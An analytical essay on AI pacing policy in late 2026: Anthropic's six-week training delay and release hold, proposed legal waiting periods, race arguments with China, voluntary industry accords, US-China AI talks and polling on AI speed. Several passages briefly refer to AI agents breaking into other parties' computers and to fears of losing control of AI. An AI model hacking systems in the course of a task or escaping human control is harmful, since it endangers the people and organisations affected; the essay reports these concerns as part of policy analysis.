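Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend and in line with human values. The misuse classifiers are like those that protect Fable 5.

The release hold affects customers immediately, but they would notice the training delay only months later, when the next model arrives late. The hold is also harder to assess, because Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently paused" general releases and pushed back some launches. Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the hold either began after that or does not apply to models like those.

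According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic is using the six-week delay for safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a number Amodei considers typical of what AI now finds across the industry. These details make the delay more credible, since a company that only wanted attention would not need to take senior engineers off its next product.

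### What a waiting period would do

Amodei also asked Congress to require a longer version of the 14-day wait. For 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety and security work would be exempt, as it is from Anthropic's own wait once the company has cleared a model for internal use.

A wait of this kind costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work twice as fast. During a 14-day wait they get through what would have taken 7 days with the new model, so they lose only 7 days. In general, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days:

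| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A fixed wait therefore slows a developer most when its new model would speed up research most, which is when Amodei thinks people most need the time. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But the wait Anthropic has adopted is mild. If no single new model more than doubles the speed of research, the company loses at most a week per model, and it decides itself which models count as advancing the frontier.

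A waiting period slows AI's improvement but doesn't limit how capable it becomes. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on capability itself. In his essay, Amodei describes a conditional version of that idea, a law that would block the training or use of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for building safer technology.

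Somebody would have to set the thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, believes people will lose control of AI on the present path. Barak thinks avoiding this would require a cap on the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set one, according to Mowshowitz.

### Delays with and without an incident

When a company pauses work after an accident, outsiders know why and can later ask whether it has fixed the problem. But the pause is only modest evidence that the company sincerely cares about safety. A company whose agents have broken into somebody else's computers has to respond, whether it cares about safety or about lawsuits, and continuing might cause a second, more expensive accident. Either motive could explain OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's pause after its July incidents.

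If a delay really sets a company back, it is better evidence when no accident prompted it, because nobody forced the company to act. Amodei stressed that Anthropic had chosen the training delay to meet a higher standard of safety, not in response to an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. But such a delay has no obvious end point. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and no outsider can say what would satisfy it.

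Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that no incident triggered its decision. In the days before the announcement, rumours spread in the industry that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed them, and Nolan notes that some experts thought the claims overblown. "No incident" does not mean that the summer's accidents played no part. Amodei had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and in November Anthropic was following his advice.

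According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its share prospectus, published in late October, saying that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. In the essay, Amodei also connected the delay to alignment and to the pace of the whole industry. The two accounts are compatible, but only the essay presented the delay as a moral example.

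### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's reason for slowing down is moral, since out-of-control agents would harm people in every country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason for not stopping is the race argument, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that AI has great benefits and that he believes developers can build it safely.

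These reasons are consistent only if the United States has time to spare. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of major Chinese ones. A six-week delay across the American industry would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. If a legal waiting period delayed every American developer by 45 days per model, as in the middle row of the table above, a six-month lead would be gone after four models unless China slowed down too.

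Amodei therefore combines his slowdown with stricter export controls, as he did in January, when he said democracies could use their lead to build AI carefully. Anthropic's delay lends that argument some support, because the company is now spending time on security. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

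The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a tension between slowing down and trying to widen the lead. It cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one scenario, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but having fewer chips doesn't make it stop. If the model is right, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would achieve more than tightening export controls, though Amodei gave the controls much more space in his September essay.

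The combination also affects how foreigners hear the moral reason. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times* calling the September proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei did propose coordination with China, but a Chinese official who reads that his government must not build AI first has little reason to see the proposal as a shared safety measure. The phrase helps Amodei with American readers but loses him support in China, whose cooperation his last step requires.

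Amodei also did not say what he would want if China agreed to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. In that case, the race argument would no longer apply, and Amodei would have only his other two reasons to persuade people who doubt that anybody can build very powerful AI safely.

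He made one promise that goes beyond pacing, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with the race argument, because authoritarian states would then be free to build AI first. Presumably he thinks an unsafe American AI would be no better than a Chinese one. If so, his argument depends mostly on the belief that Anthropic can build AI safely, and he did not say what evidence would change his mind.

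In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, on the grounds that careless competitors would carry on. In November it delayed training unilaterally, even though its competitors were still carrying on. Google, for instance, had released four frontier models since mid-October. The delay suggests that Anthropic could have kept a promise of short pauses.

### Who should write the rules?

Critics suspect that Amodei wants laws that suit Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Albergotti judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. But a sincere company can still propose rules that happen to benefit it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made this point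 after the November essay, arguing that only large developers can afford the lawyers such rules would require.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing down. Other critics accused Anthropic of having fallen behind schedule and wanting the law to hold its rivals back until it caught up. Both groups could find some motive for any proposal from a leading company, so the details of a proposal are a better basis for judging it.

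Some details count against the charge of capture. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from being sued. OpenAI's proposal in June was more convenient for developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for specifying how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anybody would measure danger. The proposed waiting period would also burden the leading developers most and give smaller ones a chance to catch up. The charge is stronger against mandatory audits and permanent evaluators, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one.

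Amodei also began making these requests before the summer's accidents. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked for mandatory testing in June. But by November, voters had elected a Democratic majority to the House of Representatives, and its leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Amodei may have expected a law anyway and wanted to influence it. That would be normal for a company, and a reason for Congress to take advice from people who don't sell AI.

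Amodei offers embedded evaluators as an answer to people who don't trust companies to police themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to his comparison with bank supervisors. They matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas an evaluator invited by a company can only complain in public. Amodei had accepted the main point by November, when he asked Congress to make evaluators compulsory and let regulators block unsafe models. In the meantime, Anthropic has admitted staff from SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture, and METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Mowshowitz believes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the same access as employees, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

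### What the delay cost

Weeks before the second essay, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. METR attributed the speedup largely to AI helping with the work. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

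At twice the speed, six weeks of progress equal twelve weeks at the old pace, which supports Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial". But if Anthropic did nothing for six weeks and worked at the new speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it once made in 92 weeks, so the delay reduces a large acceleration by only a small amount.

Anthropic's delay applies only to the pretraining of one model. Researchers can keep testing new methods and improving existing models, and they may start in January with better algorithms and more chips than they had in November, so the final model might be less than six weeks late. But the engineers whom Anthropic has moved indefinitely to safety work can't do that research. Over many months, their transfer may slow the company more than the delay does.

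Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened on 30 November and closed up 15.9 per cent, at $106.45. CNN put the company's value at about $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $200 billion. Investors did not behave as though Anthropic had made a sacrifice. If safety announcements reliably raised a company's share price, they would be useless as costly signals of sincerity, because an insincere company would gladly make them too.

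One day's trading is weak evidence of that. Investors could already have read about the training delay in the prospectus, and the price had swung widely since the shares began trading. Some buyers may have been reacting to the encryption rumours, and others may have concluded that Anthropic had very powerful models if it was afraid to release them. When he postponed the training, Amodei also could not have known how the market would respond. The rise does show that Anthropic did not lose its investors' confidence over the delay, which had been one of the more obvious risks.

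The delay helped the company's reputation less among people who worry about AI. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on the practice. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the protest.

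Some of those who stayed also have doubts. In late November, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything they had sold, and too dangerous for the public. If true, the release hold protects customers from these models, but the companies can still use them internally, which could speed up the research that Amodei wants to slow. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, told *The New York Times* that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

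## Governments' joint pledges and their refusals to slow down, 2023 to 2026

Amodei asked Congress for rules because one company's delay does not slow its competitors. Between 2023 and 2026, however, governments mostly obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies and negotiated several declarations of their own, including one in Paris that the United States and Britain declined to sign. American leaders increasingly argued that slowing down was too risky for their country, even as they talked to China about AI's dangers.

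### Four texts

| Text | What signatories promised | Likely cost to them | Who could check | Reason given, and to whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | To test new models, protect their weights, label AI-made content and publish reports | Staff time and some delay | Anyone who read the companies' own reports | Companies' duty to the public, and Americans' rights and safety |
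| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | To set risk limits, and to give up a model they could not keep within them | Possibly a whole model | Readers of each company's safety framework, and home governments that received more detail | Accountability, for an international public |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | To make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | Almost nothing | Nobody in particular | Benefits for all countries, including poorer ones |
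| White House accord, September 2026 | To set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee | Fees, staff time and perhaps embarrassment | An auditor working with the company | Safety and trust, for Americans and the world |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises. The White House gave a moral reason for them in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), writing that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before releasing them. Its public fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, put more emphasis on Americans' rights and safety. For foreign readers, it also listed 20 other governments that officials had consulted, including Kenya and Japan but not China.

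Several of the eight promises required little change from the companies. They already had good reason to guard their unreleased weights, and the eighth promise, to develop and deploy advanced AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, described their ordinary business. Testing was more of a burden, but GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the companies did not say how test results would affect their release decisions. A company could find a danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

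The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then available. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this left out any model that merely equalled GPT-4. That September, the White House fixed the problem for a second group of companies by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best (*Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023). The promises still lacked enforcement, and O'Brien and Miller reported that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The promises were meant to last until binding rules replaced them. Congress had passed none by December 2026, so the promises arguably still apply.

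At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A developer might therefore have to write off a model after spending a billion dollars to train it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the commitments would provide "transparency and accountability", according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

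However, each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether its models had crossed them. The signatories also noted that they might change their approach to any of the commitments, and would publish their reasons if they did. Anthropic, a signatory, loosened its pledge to pause in February 2026 and published its reasons. The wording of the Seoul promise probably allows this, though most people who heard the promise would not have expected it to. A later section looks at how well companies have kept such pledges.

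Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the safety pledge. Eight months later, the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist restricting its access to American technology, alleging that it was helping to modernise China's military.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds for dangers such as AI help with biological weapons. The declaration that about 60 countries, including China and India, signed in Paris the following February contained no thresholds and did not require any signatory to give up models or chips.

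The United States and Britain still refused to sign, for different reasons. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The declaration imposed no regulations, so his objection makes more sense as a message to European governments, whose digital rules he criticised in the same speech, and to American companies and voters.

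By 2026 the Trump administration wanted voluntary promises too. In August, officials met the leading companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models but kept the rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a public accord on 29 September. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House that day but did not sign.

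The signatories promised to prevent their models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways", clearly in response to the summer's break-ins. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor would assess whether each company's controls were "operating as intended". But each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so if it sets an alarm at a level that no model will reach, the auditor can still truthfully report that the alarm works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the companies have no common testing method.

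These companies accepted more outside checking than the Seoul signatories but fewer limits on releasing their models. The Seoul signatories had to explain how outsiders took part in their assessments, "if at all", while these companies promised an outside audit. But none of the accord's four layers includes a risk threshold or a promise to withhold a model. The companies promised only to fix any "issues" they found.

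Trump called the accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. He also described it as self-policing (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). An obvious alternative explanation for the accord is that the administration and the companies wanted to head off a law, five weeks before the midterm elections. However, the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology developed.

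### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have rarely promised to restrain themselves, but in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each gave up, at least on paper, the option of letting a machine order a launch faster than a president could. They had both moral reasons and reasons of national interest, since an accidental nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both countries and many others.

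The pledge required little sacrifice. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022, so the news was that China had joined. Leaders also don't normally want a computer to start a war without them. By Spence's logic, a promise that requires so little sacrifice is weak evidence of either side's sincerity, but that may not matter, because each government has its own reasons to keep it. The main exception would be a government that feared a first strike might kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system in the 1980s for that reason.

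Neither country can inspect the other's launch software. The statement also allows AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, and an officer with ten minutes to decide might simply follow the recommendation. The two governments could still agree on this limit because neither expected it to put them at a disadvantage. Slowing AI development is harder because each government fears it would lose ground by doing so.

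### The case against slowing down

Trump rejected new guardrails within two days of Amodei's September essay. Axios reported him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and promised never to "stifle" AI.

Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports that he opposed new rules that could slow development but said the authorities could step in when needed, as they had with Fable 5 in June. This leaves the decision with the president and commits him to nothing in advance, so companies and foreign customers have to guess when he will act.

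Vance had made the race argument more fully in Paris, where he said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. But three months later, when an interviewer from *The New York Times* asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, he said he did not know, partly because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

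The argument has three premises:

1. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
2. Even a small lead in AI will decide which country is more powerful.
3. Safety rules cost speed, and so reduce the lead.

China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its position close behind the United States both support the first premise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position may see a joint slowdown as a way to keep it in second place.

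China already makes developers register many generative AI services with its internet regulator before launch. American federal law has no such requirement. The Chinese rules are largely about political content, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would delay its best models for safety. But the United States has not publicly offered China a joint slowdown, and nobody can say how China would respond to one.

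The evidence for the second premise is mostly theoretical. If AI soon does most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can close it. Past technologies offer little support. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not gain lasting dominance from it, though bombs, unlike AI, cannot help design their successors. A few months' lead does help defenders in cybersecurity, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the lead decides everything.

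Some rules slow developers much more than others. A ban on training would stop a developer completely, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait probably delays each model by a week or less. The accord itself gives a reason to doubt the third premise. Its signatories called the audits critical and promised to carry them out "regardless of whether this is required". If they mean it, a law requiring the same audits would delay them little further. The law might still bring lawsuits and paperwork, but it would also bind competitors that hadn't signed the accord.

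A simple example shows how the first two premises fit together. Suppose the outcomes are worth the following to the United States, and that China faces the same choice with matching numbers:

| | China slows | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States slows | 8 | 0 |
| United States races | 10 if a small lead is decisive, 6 if it is not | 3 |

If a small lead is decisive, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Racing has a payoff of 10 and slowing 8 if China slows, and racing has a payoff of 3 and slowing 0 if China races. If the lead is not decisive, racing while China slows is worth only 6, because it brings a higher risk of accidents and an advantage that soon fades. If *p* is the probability that China slows, slowing is then worth 8*p* to the United States and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above 60 per cent.

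Even when a lead would be decisive, both countries prefer slowing together (8 each) to racing together (3 each). If each could verify what the other was doing and respond quickly, neither could expect to race alone for long, so they would in effect be choosing between slowing together and racing together. Although the race argument is a good reason not to slow down alone, it is therefore a poor reason to refuse to negotiate.

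Critics of the race argument say that it blocks agreement by assuming that agreement is impossible. Suppose, for example, that a small lead is not decisive and China thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the United States would slow down. China should then slow down too. But if American leaders keep promising never to slow down, and China's estimate falls to 20 per cent, China should race. Americans would then take China's refusal to slow down as proof that agreement had been impossible.

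Defenders of the refusal to slow down can argue that China might cheat on an agreement. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what the chips inside are doing, and a country that expected inspections could hide some of its work. This is a serious objection to signing an agreement today, but also a reason to start working on verification, which requires talks between the US and Chinese governments. The administration began some talks in September, while Trump was still telling Americans that there would be no brakes.

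### One dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Each government announced this in its own words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
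| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial". The White House told Americans that he and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Beijing kept "artificial intelligence" in its English announcement. Trump could therefore present the talks at home as China accepting his term, while Chinese readers saw an ordinary diplomatic agreement between equals. Four days later, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

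The difference is mostly harmless because both governments described the same talks and the same channel. It could matter if either later argued that "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced systems. A fairly ordinary agent can shut down a hospital's computers, and the channel would be less useful if officials had to debate whether the agent was intelligent enough for them to report it.

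The two governments also emphasised different things. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described the preparatory talks as part of trade and economic consultations. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had stressed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48. In November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

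The September announcement did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would trigger it. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a report whenever an agent broke into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

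Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises, and none of the accord's four layers requires a company to tell the government about an incident, so American officials could not warn Beijing about incidents that companies did not disclose. A modest agreement with China may therefore require the kind of domestic rule that Trump has rejected, although a duty to report accidents would hardly slow companies down.

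### Shenzhen and the midterm elections

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. If his account is right, they extended the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented this as one of the trip's main achievements.

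Xinhua's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This could include armies, but it does not commit China's forces to a particular rule. Bessent's version is also easy to satisfy, since an operation in which one officer approved hundreds of targets chosen by a machine would involve a human being.

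Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called them "minimum guardrails". Two months earlier, Trump had told Americans that a smart president was a sufficient guardrail. The two statements are consistent if he sees an agreement with Xi as something a smart president does. But the agreement weakens his case against rules at home, because he now accepts that China may keep to some limits on AI.

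Neither government treated the agreement as a reason to compete less. Bessent told CNBC that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. At the press conference where he announced the safety mechanisms, Trump suggested that chip exports had helped other countries catch up. He said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. The proposed ban gave allies, who had just heard about cooperation with China, a new reason to worry about their own access.

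The midterm elections on 3 November affected both the China talks and the prospects for rules at home. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought a farm deal with China would help Trump politically after Republican losses, particularly in agricultural states. That gives Trump a reason to keep relations with Beijing friendly. But analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new politics in Washington and the chip restrictions could strain the truce.

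The new Democratic majority in the US House of Representatives, whose leader has promised AI regulation, takes office in January 2027. Polls that ask voters to weigh safety against competition with China, examined in the next section, suggest how popular such rules might be. The House can hold hearings and demand documents, but it cannot pass a law without the Senate, and Trump could veto one. By December the elections had therefore changed what Congress was likely to discuss but had not changed developers' legal obligations.

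Democrats could start from the accord, since six companies have already said they will carry out its audits and that it might make sense to require the audits. The administration is preparing its own proposals. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February. Before then, Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce will expire on 10 January unless they extend it.

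## What polls and experiments show about public support

Trump said in September 2026 that the country would not slow AI development, but most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. They might still reject a particular reason that a company or an official gave for slowing down, or be unwilling to accept the downsides. Pollsters have measured support for restraint many times, but researchers have seldom tested which reasons persuade people, and have hardly ever asked whether people would accept specific downsides.

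### Slower, but ahead of China

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked Americans in September 2026 about the speed of AI development. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64 per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was an "extremely" or "very" important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave those ratings to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

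CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, a few days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but very few want to stop it, and most think the United States must develop AI faster than China.

If 80 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll rated human control highly and 48 per cent rated competition with China highly, at least 28 per cent must have rated both highly. Some of them may think that safety rules would barely slow development, and others may want China to slow down too. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if they made American companies less competitive. Amodei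 proposes roughly this combination, with a slower industry and tighter export controls, although a poll cannot show whether it would work.

How much Americans care about the lead depends partly on how the pollster asks:

- RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans from the spring of that year. They rated the importance of US leadership from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest". Of these, 37 per cent chose 10 and 72 per cent chose at least 6.
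- Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June. It found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important.

RAND took its result as a "resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win the race. RAND's and Pew's results may not be far apart, even though Pew's 43 per cent sounds much less enthusiastic. Somebody who thinks leadership "somewhat important" could easily choose 6 or 7 on RAND's scale. RAND ran its survey on its own initiative, and Pew, the Associated Press and CBS News published theirs as part of their regular polling, so none of these results comes from a campaign group. Neither RAND nor Pew asked what people would give up to stay ahead.

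In Pew's survey, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, while 18 per cent considered them equal and 33 per cent were not sure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, in which 15 per cent were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

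These beliefs could make the race argument more or less persuasive. A voter who thinks China is ahead may want the United States to hurry, or may think it has no lead for safety rules to put at risk. Either way, the beliefs are a problem for Amodei, because he asks Americans to use some of their lead for safety and most of them don't think they have one.

Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered leading in AI extremely or very important. The parties differed less on the speed of AI development. In an *Economist* poll that ended on 1 June, 66 per cent of Republicans and 71 per cent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). By September, in the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans did. Some Republicans may have followed Trump, who had just rejected a slowdown. But the two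 polls used different samples and slightly different questions, so Republican opinion may not have changed.

Views of the AI race also vary by age. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. Poll results differ on which age group is more concerned about speed. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while a poll from early 2026, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think things were moving too fast. Fox News had asked about the use of AI, not its development, so older voters may think AI use is moving too fast and still want America to build the best models.

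### When people have to choose

Most of these questions let people call every goal important. When a poll makes people choose between goals, caution usually wins by a wide margin. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025, using one Democratic and one Republican polling firm. Asked to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 voters chose the careful approach.

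*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted on 3–7 April 2026. A majority wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might give up its lead to China. Support was weaker among Republicans, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them. Swartz works for Change Research and names no outside sponsor.

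An older poll shows how much the alternatives matter. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a more cautious path in AI, surveyed 1,040 Americans in June 2024 and shared the results with TIME. It asked two questions that forced people to choose:

| Poll | Cautious choice | Competitive choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, to manage potential risks to the US | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 to 20 |
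| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75 per cent of Democrats and of Republicans chose caution |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Using America's advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing | Building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50 to 23 |
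| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead | Keeping the lead instead of adopting stricter rules | A majority chose stricter rules |

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, many more respondents supported caution when it meant only being careful than when it meant a specific and ambitious policy. About a quarter chose neither side of the more specific question. A politician who cites the 75 per cent as support for a particular law is therefore probably overstating that support.

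Fox News's cautious option mentioned risks to the United States, and the AI Policy Institute's mentioned terrorists and foreign adversaries. Both therefore gave people a national-interest reason to choose caution as well as one to choose speed. Someone who cares only about American security could have chosen either, so these results do not show that the public puts morality before the national interest.

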